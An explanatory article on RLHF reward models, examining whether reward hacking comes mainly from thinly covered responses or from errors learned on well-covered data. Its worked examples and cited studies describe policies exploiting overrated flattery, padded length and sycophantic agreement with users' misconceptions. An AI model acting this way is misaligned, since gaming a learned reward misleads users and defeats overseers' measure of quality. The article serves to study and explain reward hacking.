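# Do reward model errors come from rarely visited states? Data coverage and reward hacking

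## How reward models are trained and what coverage means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards qualities that people can recognize but cannot write down as a formula, such as the helpfulness of an answer. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any output. The system then learns to produce outputs that score highly. Because the reward model has learned from a limited number of comparisons, some of its scores are wrong, and training can steer the system towards outputs that score highly but lack the quality the score should indicate. This is called reward hacking. A common explanation is that the harmful errors occur where there is little comparison data, but researchers disagree about how much reward hacking this explains.

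RLHF had its early successes in Atari games and became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one of several stages in training today's language models. For mathematics and programming, developers now often use a program that checks the answer instead of a reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such checks usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. RLHF therefore remains necessary for tone, safety and general helpfulness.

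### From comparisons to a trained policy

The policy is the model being trained. It defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and it starts as a copy of the reference policy, usually a language model that developers have fine-tuned on example answers. In the standard method, the reference policy generates two or more responses to each prompt, and human judges choose the one they prefer. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the template, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and another 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed.

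Developers then fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives responses A and B to a prompt *x* the scores *r*(*x*, A) and *r*(*x*, B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 1. The difference is 2, so the formula predicts that a judge picks A with probability 0.88. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the judge's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.13 if the judge picked A and 2.13 if the judge picked B.

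Scores of 103 and 101 would give the same 0.88, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Zhao (2026) therefore concludes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a reward model does not measure on an absolute scale. Its zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, and its scores for responses far from the labelled ones are extrapolations that no judge has checked.

The last step is to optimize the policy against this learned reward. Reinforcement learning does so by repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them and making the high-scoring ones more probable. To stop the policy from drifting too far, developers subtract a penalty for its distance from the reference policy:

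$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here π is the policy, π<sub>ref</sub> the reference policy, KL a measure of distance defined below, and β the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Zhao derives the exact solution to this objective, in which the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1, a response that the reward model overrates by 3 points therefore becomes about 20 times more probable than it should be, relative to a correctly scored one. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 400.

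Best-of-N sampling is a simpler method that does not change the policy's parameters. The reference policy generates N responses to the prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

### Why a whole response can count as one step

Reinforcement learning developed around problems with many steps, where at each step the policy faces a state, takes an action and reaches a new state. Text generation fits this description if each action adds one token, meaning a word or part of one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example in which the state is "The color of the sky", the action "is" turns it into "The color of the sky is", and the action "blue" finishes the text. These transitions involve no chance, because the next state is always the old text plus the new token.

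Most work on RLHF treats the whole response as a single action. The prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, and the reward model scores only the finished text. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, which has one decision per episode. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the usual token-by-token description reduces to this simpler one. A "rarely visited state" is then a prompt together with a kind of response that seldom occurs.

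Single steps matter again when something other than the policy also affects what happens next. In a video game or a robotics task, the result of an action isn't known in advance. The same is true when a language model works as an agent, calling tools and reading their output. *SeeUPO* (2026) makes the same distinction between single-turn tasks, which reduce to contextual bandits, and multi-turn tasks, which have real transitions between states.

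### Density ratio, KL divergence and the coverage coefficient

Coverage is the degree to which the training data represents the responses that a given policy produces. The basic quantity behind it is the density ratio, the probability of a response under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Averaging the ratio, or its logarithm, over the optimized policy's own responses gives two summary measures:

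$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right], \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The average logarithm is the KL divergence, measured in nats. The plain average, *C*, is the coverage coefficient in the form used in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025). An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of 0 and a coverage coefficient of 1. Large values of *C* mean poor coverage.

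A prompt might have only three possible responses: a plain answer, a detailed answer, and an answer full of flattery that the reward model overrates.

| Response | Reference policy | Optimized policy | Density ratio | Share of KL divergence | Share of coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 | −0.21 | 0.15 |
| Detailed | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Flattering | 0.02 | 0.32 | 16 | 0.89 | 5.12 |
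| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.68 | 5.65 |

Optimization also multiplies the weight of errors on the flattering answer by 16. If the reward model's squared error on that answer is 4, it adds only 0.08 to the average error on the reference policy's responses, but 1.28 to the average after optimization.

KL divergence is the usual measure of how far a policy has moved, but it responds weakly to such cases because the logarithm compresses large ratios. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Importance of Online Data* that a bounded KL divergence still permits exponentially large density ratios. For example, suppose a policy gives 5% probability to a response that the reference policy would write once in a million attempts, and scales down all other probabilities in proportion. Its KL divergence is only 0.49 nats, less than in the table, but its coverage coefficient is about 2,500.

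Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as probable as it was under the original model. The standard formula for its KL divergence from that model is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 nats for N = 1,000.

### Three meanings of "rarely visited"

Some kinds of response may be rare or absent in the comparison data. Suppose a dataset holds 30,000 pairs, and the reference policy, which wrote all 60,000 responses, uses some odd style once in every 20,000 responses. Judges will have seen that style about three times, so the reward model's score for it depends on about three comparisons and whatever the model extrapolates from other text.

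A response can also be rare under the reference policy. If that policy generated the responses in the comparison data, this is nearly the same as being rare in the data. But Zhao notes that the rejected responses may come from an earlier version of the model, a deliberately adversarial generator or human writers. The data can then include many examples of a style the reference policy never uses and none of a style it uses regularly, so density ratios against the reference policy are a poor guide to coverage. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) instead uses a coverage coefficient for the directly relevant mismatch, between the reward model's training data and the optimized policy's responses.

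Finally, a state can be rare under every policy. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, call a state significant if at least one policy reaches it with a probability above some small threshold. Their toy example has five states, one of which no action can reach, while another is reachable with a probability of one in a million at best. With a threshold of one in 100,000, both are insignificant, and a learner can ignore them. Even a badly wrong reward estimate in such a state barely changes the average reward of any policy. (The argument assumes that rewards have a limited range. It would not cover a one-in-a-million catastrophe of unlimited cost.)

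In single-turn text generation, this last category is almost empty. The policy chooses every token of the response, so for any response, some policy would write it every time. The only exceptions come from the prompts, which the policy doesn't control. A prompt that users rarely send stays rare whatever the policy does.

The dangerous responses are those that are rare in the data but easy for an optimized policy to reach, such as the odd style from the 30,000 pairs. If the reward model mistakenly scores that style above everything else, best-of-1,000 sampling will return it for about 5% of prompts, nearly a thousand times its original frequency. Liu and colleagues note more generally that optimization changes the distribution of responses, that the policy may favour outputs that were rare or absent in the comparisons, and that accurate predictions on the old distribution don't guarantee accurate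 predictions on the new one.

### Missing data and disagreement among judges

A reward model may be unsure which of two responses is better because it has too little data or because the process it models has some randomness. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, which no model can predict with better than 50% accuracy, however much training data it has.

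When judges have different tastes, collecting more labels doesn't remove the uncertainty about which response a judge will prefer. If judges split evenly over a pair, the best-fitting reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula is zero, and a thousand more labels from the same pool of judges won't change that. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind two public datasets and found that judges disagreed substantively on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Carelessness explained little of this. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. In one example, two models were asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One wrote 356 words and the other 53, and judges disagreed about which response they preferred.

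The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored contested pairs about as decisively as pairs on which judges agreed, even when the training data included every individual label. Skywork-Reward, a large public model, gave the higher-scoring response an average winning probability of 0.84 when judges agreed and 0.76 when most judges had called a tie.

Uncertainty from lack of data and uncertainty from disagreement among people need different measurements. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates the first from the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, and the second from the spread of people's ratings. A pair of responses with a thousand labels is well covered in every sense of the term, even if people disagree about which response is better. Collecting more labels for it, or penalizing responses for thin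 data, would not resolve that disagreement.

### Overoptimization, and where the errors might lie

The learned reward is meant to estimate a quality called the true reward. Optimizing the learned reward usually improves the true reward at first, but past some point the true reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising. This stage is called overoptimization. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

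Observing overoptimization requires measuring the true reward throughout training, and human judgments are too expensive to collect on that scale. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and used the gold model's scores as the true reward. This setup is less realistic than using human judges because the gold model always labels the response it scores higher as the better one. Its labels therefore contain none of the disagreement that real judges show.

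A reward model can predict held-out comparisons well and still fail under optimization, because failure depends on its error on the responses that optimization selects. Zhao gives the example of length. Judges often prefer detailed answers, since terse ones leave out important qualifications, and the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality. The policy then learns to pad its answers. One explanation is that the padded answers are longer than any in the comparisons, so the reward model had to extrapolate. Another is that it had already learned to overvalue length from thousands of ordinary answers.

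Three views differ on where the exploited errors lie. On the coverage view, they lie mainly among responses that the comparison data barely represents, where the reward model extrapolates. On the learned-error view, reward models also acquire exploitable errors where comparisons are plentiful, because the labels or the model's way of fitting them favour the wrong features. On the selection view, every score has some error, and picking the highest-scoring responses tends to select overestimated ones, wherever they are.

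## The view that errors come from states the data barely covers

The idea that reward hacking happens mainly where data is scarce comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try new actions. Hospital records, a typical source of such data, show how patients responded to the usual treatments but contain little about combinations that doctors rarely prescribe, so an estimate of how well a rare combination works may be badly wrong. RLHF with a fixed reward model is similar. The policy generates new responses throughout training, but no judge compares them, so the reward model still relies on its original comparisons.

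### Value estimates for actions missing from the data

Offline algorithms usually learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) used the term "extrapolation error" for the unrealistic values that these functions assign to actions outside the dataset. The most obvious cause is a lack of similar data. When an action's results vary by chance, a few recorded outcomes can also be unrepresentative. Even with plentiful data, errors can be large, because training weights each error by how often the state occurs in the dataset, and a new policy may spend most of its time in states that are rare in the dataset.

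Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. In the most telling experiment, two agents trained together for a million time steps with the same algorithm and the same data, but only one chose the actions. The other agent did much worse in every trial. When the data came from a trained expert, the learner soon began choosing actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. Adding a lot of random noise to the actions to make the data more varied didn't solve the problem either. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) extended the test to Atari games, with a single policy supplying all the data. Standard algorithms again performed poorly, and even algorithms designed for fixed datasets did no better than that policy.

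The errors can do harm even if they aren't biased in either direction. If some unfamiliar actions look better than they are and others look worse, an algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimated value will pick one that looks better than it is. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that an agent that can act in the world corrects such mistakes, because it tries the overrated action, receives less reward than it expected and lowers its estimate. An agent learning from a fixed dataset can't try the action, so it never receives the reward that would correct its estimate.

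Two differences limit how far these results apply to language models. First, a value function learns partly from its own estimates of later states, so one bad estimate can spread to others and the values can diverge. A reward model for whole responses avoids this problem because it learns only from judges' choices. The second difference, which makes RLHF harder, is that human comparisons are noisy and may systematically favour the wrong response, while the datasets Fujimoto and colleagues used record the true reward of each action. They proved that, in a finite, deterministic environment, a policy that stays within the recorded states and actions has no extrapolation error, but staying close to the data offers less protection when the data may be wrong.

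### Why overestimates do more damage than underestimates

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 responses and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The system still returns the best response if the model scores it correctly and underrates the other 999. But if the model overrates one bad response by enough, the system returns that response, even if the other 999 scores are correct.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, formalized this asymmetry in a theorem about any choice made by maximizing an estimate. The loss from choosing the option with the highest estimate is at most the sum of two terms. The first is small if at least one good option is not seriously underestimated. The second is the largest overestimate among all the options, so it is small only if no option is badly overestimated.

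For offline learning, the options are policies. A dataset from an expert easily satisfies the requirement about underestimation, because it shows that at least one policy is good, but it does little to rule out overestimates of the others. An algorithm that takes its estimates at face value can therefore fail even with nearly unlimited data from an excellent policy. To guarantee a good result, the dataset would have to be informative about every policy the algorithm might choose. Buckman and colleagues expect such failures to be common in practice. There are far more bad policies than good ones, and most policies are poorly covered, so the most overrated policy will probably be a bad one.

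It is very hard for a dataset to cover every policy. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, notes that in the board game Go almost every position is reachable under some policy, so a dataset would have to cover almost all of them. Text is even harder to cover. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, consider a tree in which every path is a possible policy. They show that no dataset can cover all the paths well, because however the data is spread, some path has a density ratio at least as large as the number of paths. Text generation has this tree structure, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10<sup>47</sup> different responses of ten tokens.

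### Splitting the loss into two errors

The same argument applies to RLHF through a short calculation. Let *r*\* be the true reward, *r̂* the learned reward and π̂ the policy trained on the learned reward. To measure the loss, we need some other policy to compare it with, called the comparator and written π<sub>c</sub>. It could be the best possible policy or simply the reference policy. Adding and subtracting the learned reward of both policies gives

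$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^*] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[r^* - \hat r]}_{\text{underestimate on the comparator}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]}_{\text{comparator's lead in learned reward}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*]}_{\text{overestimate on the trained policy}}$$

If training succeeded, the trained policy's learned reward is at least as high as the comparator's, so the comparator's lead is zero or negative. The loss is then at most the underestimate on the comparator's responses plus the overestimate on the trained policy's responses. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) derives a version in which the objective for both policies includes a KL penalty, and the same two errors bound the loss. The arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward model does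 not affect the bound, because adding a constant to every score raises the overestimate and lowers the underestimate by the same amount.

The earlier example of plain, detailed and flattering answers can illustrate the calculation. Suppose their true rewards are 1, 2 and 0.5, and the reward model's only mistake is scoring the flattering answer 2.5. Both policies have the same probabilities as before.

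| Policy | Average learned reward | Average true reward | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1.41 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| Optimized | 1.86 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

The learned reward rises by 0.45 while the true reward falls by 0.15. The reward model hasn't changed, and its average overestimate grew from 0.04 to 0.64 only because the policy now produces the overrated answer 16 times as often.

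This growth is hard to control because the trained policy depends on the reward model's mistakes. Training moves the policy towards responses that score highly, including those that do so by mistake. A comparator policy that is fixed without looking at the data doesn't depend on these mistakes, so overestimates and underestimates on its responses tend to cancel. Xiong and colleagues put this in statistical terms, noting that the errors and the distribution over which they are averaged come from the same dataset, so the usual results about averages of independent errors don't apply.

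The argument so far applies to errors of any origin. The coverage view adds that large errors occur mainly where data is sparse. If two responses are equally good, the standard error of their fitted reward difference after *n* comparisons is about 2/√*n*, which is 0.02 after 10,000 comparisons and 0.5 after 16. A policy searching for large overestimates should therefore find most of them among responses with few comparisons. Xiong and colleagues explain the overoptimization curve of Gao and colleagues this way, arguing that the policy's early responses resemble the training data but its later, higher-scoring ones do not. The standard error calculation assumes that judges' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the reward model is flexible enough to fit the true reward. Without those assumptions, an error can persist however many comparisons there are.

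### A response compared only once

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example in which a single unlucky comparison ruins the policy. There are three possible responses, called arms. Arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. The dataset compares arms 1 and 2 a thousand times but arms 1 and 3 only once.

By the Bradley-Terry formula, arm 1 should beat arm 3 with probability 0.73, so the judge picks arm 3 in the only comparison between them with probability 0.27. If that happens, raising arm 3's score always reduces the loss, because no other comparison involves arm 3. The best fit therefore puts arm 3 infinitely far above arm 1. Meanwhile, the thousand other comparisons keep the difference between arms 1 and 2 near its correct value of 1.

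A KL penalty can't prevent the resulting failure. Suppose the reference policy chooses the three arms with probabilities 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, and the penalty weight β is 1. The optimized policy multiplies each arm's probability by *e*<sup>*r̂*/β</sup>, where *r̂* is the arm's estimated reward, and rescales. Its behaviour therefore depends on how long the reward model has trained on the unlucky comparison.

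| Learned lead of arm 3 over arm 1 | Loss on their one comparison | Optimized probability of arm 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 97% |
| 15 | 0.0000003 | 99.98% |

A policy that always chooses arm 3 has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, so its penalty is at most 6.9β, while the learned reward can grow without limit. A larger β delays the failure until arm 3 has a larger lead in learned reward, but no finite β prevents it once the reward model has fully fitted the data. The final policy always chooses arm 3, whose true reward is 0.

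The formal version of the example covers datasets of any size. If each of *n* comparisons involves arm 3 with probability 1/*n*, the chance of exactly one such comparison is about 0.37, and the chance that arm 3 wins it is 0.27. Their product is about 0.1, consistent with the theorem's guarantee that the failure has a probability of at least 0.09. The failure becomes more likely with more arms. If ten arms each face arm 1 once, the chance that at least one of them wins is 0.96, and language models have vastly more than ten possible responses.

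Zhu and colleagues call this imbalance the root cause of overoptimization, but the example leaves out two features of real reward models. First, developers usually train a reward model for only about one pass through the data. Zhu and colleagues show that after one training step from equal scores, the difference between two arms' scores is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). Arm 1 would have about 461 net wins and arm 3 would have one, so arm 1 would rank first by a wide margin. In their experiments with reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters, models fitted the standard way began to overfit after one or two passes.

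The example also treats each arm as separate, so nothing learned about arm 2 affects the score of arm 3. A neural network would transfer some of what it learned from similar responses, which could correct the unlucky score or introduce a different mistake. Zhu and colleagues accept in their conclusion that bias, as well as the random variation in their example, may contribute to overoptimization. With a fixed pattern of comparisons and enough data, the fitted rewards in the example converge to the true ones, so the example can't produce an error that persists in well-covered responses.

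### How poor coverage multiplies an average error

The coverage coefficient *C* from the previous section limits how much a reward model's average error can grow when the optimized policy replaces the reference policy. Writing *w* for the density ratio π̂/π<sub>ref</sub>, the average error under the new policy equals an average under the reference policy in which each response has weight *w*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}|\hat r - r^*| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[w\,|\hat r - r^*|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[(\hat r - r^*)^2]} = \sqrt{C \cdot \varepsilon^2}$$

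The inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, a standard limit on the average of a product. The last step holds because the average of *w*² over the reference policy's responses equals the average of *w* over the optimized policy's responses, which is the definition of *C*. Here ε² is the mean squared error on the reference policy's responses.

If ε² is 0.01, the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's responses is 0.1. If *C* is 100, the average error on the optimized policy's responses can be as large as √(100 × 0.01) = 1.0, ten times as much. In the example with flattering answers, *C* is 5.65 and ε² is 0.08, so the bound is 0.67. The actual average error was 0.64, close to the bound because the error and the increase in probability fall on the same answer. If the reward model had instead erred on the plain answer, which becomes less common, optimization would have reduced the average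 error.

For best-of-N sampling, the density ratio never exceeds N, so *C* doesn't either. With the same mean squared error of 0.01, the average error is at most 0.2 for best-of-4 and about 3.2 for best-of-1,000. Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit on *C*.

Applying the bound to both errors in the decomposition limits the total loss to at most √(*C*<sub>c</sub>ε²) + √(*C*ε²), where *C*<sub>c</sub> is the comparator's coverage coefficient. Jiang and Xie explain that it is reasonable to require the data to contain information about a good policy, since there would otherwise be little hope of finding one. But the data must also cover the policy that training produces, which nobody knows in advance. The simplest guarantee therefore requires coverage of all policies. Algorithms that give low scores to thinly covered options need the data to cover only the comparator.

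The bounds in Jiang and Xie's survey depend on the ratio of the coverage coefficient to the number of data points, so a hundredfold increase in the coefficient requires a hundred times as much data to keep the same guarantee. For problems with many steps, the bounds also include a factor for how far ahead rewards matter, because errors accumulate along the way.

The bound depends on both coverage and average error, so it doesn't by itself show that poor coverage causes reward hacking. A reward model with a large error on ordinary responses can mislead a policy even when the policy's coverage coefficient is close to 1. The coverage view must also assume that the average error on ordinary responses is small and that reward hacking begins when optimization multiplies that error.

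### A loss that no algorithm can rule out

A better algorithm might seem able to avoid the multiplication by using the reward model more cleverly. Huang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always do so. Their theorem concerns a system that can draw samples from the reference policy, look up their probabilities and ask the reward model for scores. For any such algorithm, and any level of coverage *C*\* from 16 up to the largest possible value, there is a true reward and a reward model with mean squared error ε² for which the algorithm falls short of some comparator by at least

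$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C^* \cdot \varepsilon^2}$$

The comparator's coverage coefficient is at most *C*\*. With *C*\* = 100 and ε² = 0.01, the guaranteed loss is 0.25. The formula for this loss has the same form as the upper bound, so the upper bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor without further assumptions.

Consider a reward model that gives every response the same score, and a rare style that makes up 1% of the reference policy's responses. Suppose the rare style's true reward is 1.0 above its score in one possible world and 1.0 below it in another, while all other scores are correct. In both worlds, the mean squared error is 0.01, and a policy that always uses the rare style has a coverage coefficient of 100. The algorithm receives the same information in both worlds. Compared with the best policy, using the rare style loses 1.0 in the world where it is bad, and avoiding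 it loses 1.0 in the world where it is good. Choosing between the two at random loses 0.5 on average in each world.

The theorem applies to every possible algorithm in this setting, but it shows only that a bad combination of true reward and reward model exists, not that the reward models people actually train have errors of this kind. Huang and colleagues also note that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, so their bounds may be too pessimistic.

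The theorem also concerns how well the data covers the comparator, not the policy the algorithm learns. In the world where the rare style is good, a cautious algorithm that avoids it misses an improvement but hasn't engaged in reward hacking. The lower bound therefore shows that thin data unavoidably hurts performance, either because the algorithm acts on false high scores or because it passes up true ones.

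### The same problem without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known of the methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives the reward that any policy implies for each response, β ln(π/π<sub>ref</sub>), up to a constant for each prompt. DPO adjusts the policy to fit these implied rewards to the judges' choices. If reward hacking came only from flaws specific to separate reward models, DPO should avoid it.

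*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with three responses to show that a policy can minimise the DPO loss while favouring a response absent from the data. One comparison favours response A over B, another favours B over A, and no comparison involves C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the loss depends only on the ratio of their new probabilities and is lowest when they remain equal. Policies that give A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, or 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, or 0.005, 0.005 and 0.99 therefore all fit the data equally well. In the extreme case, the policy always writes C and the loss is still at its minimum.

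The loss permits this outcome but doesn't require it, so Rafailov and colleagues also tested what training does in practice. They built a small tree with three possible actions at each step, to imitate how a language model writes token by token. The dataset held a single comparison between two paths. After the usual initial training on the preferred path, DPO and two related methods all shifted substantial probability to paths outside the dataset, and both paths in the dataset became less probable.

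In larger experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained language models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven different strengths of KL penalty, and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries. Letting the policy move further from the reference policy produced the familiar rise and then fall in quality. With a weak penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter models were at their best after only a quarter of the training data. These results show that overoptimization doesn't require a separate reward model. However, the researchers could trace where the extra probability went only in the small tree, so the larger experiments don't show that it went to poorly covered responses.

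Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs better coverage than standard RLHF does. They distinguish global coverage from local coverage. Global coverage means that every policy's density ratio to the reference policy stays below some constant, which requires the reference policy to give every possible response at least a small probability. Local coverage bounds the ratio only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

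Their proof that DPO needs global coverage also uses three responses, of which the reference policy can produce only two. Suppose DPO learns implied rewards for those two that are both too low by 0.1. This small error doesn't affect how the two compare, because it is the same for both. But their probabilities now add up to less than one, and the remainder goes to the third response. With β = 1, the remainder is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 10%. With β = 0.1, it is 63%.

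The policy now writes a response that the reference policy never would, which makes its KL divergence infinite. Under the objective that includes a KL penalty, its performance is therefore minus infinity. (This sounds worse than it is. The true reward is bounded in their setting, so only the penalty becomes infinite.)

Standard RLHF avoids this failure because it samples responses from the policy during training and penalizes their KL divergence directly. Song and colleagues call such methods online, although they collect no new human judgments. If the learned reward always lies between −*R* and *R*, a policy can gain at most 2*R* over the reference policy. A policy whose penalty, β times its KL divergence, exceeded 2*R* would score worse than the reference policy, so the optimal policy's KL divergence is at most 2*R*/β. Local coverage within this limit is then enough to bound the loss.

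The argument depends heavily on the learned reward being bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF fails too if the reward of an unseen response can grow without limit, as it does in the three-arm example. In practice, developers often clip or normalize the rewards. If clipping limited arm 3's lead over arm 1 to 3 points, the KL penalty in the table above would hold arm 3's probability to about 3%.

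Even with bounded rewards, the guarantee can be weak. With *R* = 1 and β = 1, the KL divergence is at most 2 nats and density ratios are at most *e*², or about 7. With *R* = 5 and β = 0.1, these limits rise to 100 nats and *e*<sup>100</sup>, a number with 44 digits. The theorem still holds, but limits this loose don't rule out anything a developer might worry about. The theorem separates the two kinds of method most clearly when the penalty is strong.

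Song and colleagues tested their theory by adding to DPO a KL penalty on the policy's own samples, which requires no new human judgments. On the same Reddit task, the penalty reduced the KL divergence of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 69 to 49 nats and raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones from 44% to 50%. A smaller model improved by a similar amount. These results fit the prediction that DPO performs worse because its policy drifts toward responses outside the data, although a stronger restraint on the policy could also help for other reasons.

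### When a model can score a response it has never seen

Reward models work because they generalize from features that responses share. Density ratios ignore these features and treat every response as unrelated to every other. If density ratios alone determined its errors, a reward model would be useless on almost everything, since nearly every long response it scores is absent from its training data.

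Song and colleagues give an example with three responses and two features. Response A has only the first feature, C has only the second, and B has half of each. The features could be assertion and evidence, in which case A only asserts its conclusion and C gives only evidence. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, it changes by the same amount from A to B as from B to C. Judges' comparisons between A and B are then enough to score C, which never appears in the data. A policy trained on those comparisons can correctly make C more probable than A or B.

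Coverage therefore depends on what the reward model can represent as well as on the data. For models that are weighted sums of features, Jiang and Xie show that the dataset needs to vary in every direction of feature space that the new policy uses. This condition can hold even if some density ratios are infinite. The coverage view is then more plausible for language models, because a dataset of realistic size could satisfy the condition. The view is also harder to test, because how unusual a response looks to a reader may not indicate how well the data cover its features.

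Correct extrapolation depends on having the right features and the right formula. If people value some evidence but find an answer that is all evidence unreadable, the weighted sum will overrate C, and a million more comparisons between A and B won't reveal the mistake. Response length is probably a real example of this problem. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the variation in DPO's implied rewards in smaller models and under stricter KL limits. They suggest that a model with limited capacity extrapolates from simple features. Correcting the training objective for length changed how quality varied with KL divergence, but overoptimization remained.

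## The view that errors are also learned where data is plentiful

The coverage view assumes that judges are right on average and that the reward model can represent the true reward. On the learned-error view, these assumptions are often false, so a reward model can be badly wrong about responses that judges have compared thousands of times.

Suppose users state a mistaken belief, and the reference policy corrects them half the time and agrees with them half the time. A correction has a true reward of 1 and agreement a true reward of 0. By the Bradley-Terry formula, accurate judges would pick the correction in 73% of comparisons. But these judges like agreement and pick it 60% of the time, so the fitted reward is higher for agreement by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Collecting more comparisons reduces the standard error of that difference, from 0.20 with 100 comparisons to 0.02 with 10,000,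 but the estimate still converges to the wrong value.

With a KL penalty weight β of 0.1, a policy trained on this reward agrees with the user 98% of the time, and its average true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.02. The policy hacks the reward using answers that were already common before training. Neither answer can become more than twice as probable as it was, so the coverage coefficient is only 1.9.

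### Judges who prefer agreement

Sycophancy, the tendency to seek a user's approval in unwanted ways, is the best-studied error of this kind. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers chose the more helpful of two responses. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's views, then fitted a logistic regression to predict the crowd-workers' choices from these features. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on new pairs, roughly the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

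Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response won, and truthfulness also helped. The effects were modest, as no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether people would choose the truth over a persuasive falsehood. They collected 266 misconceptions and, for each, compared a sycophantic answer with a correction. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic answer to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually preferred the correction, but it still chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd-workers, who had no internet access, also favoured the explained correction overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

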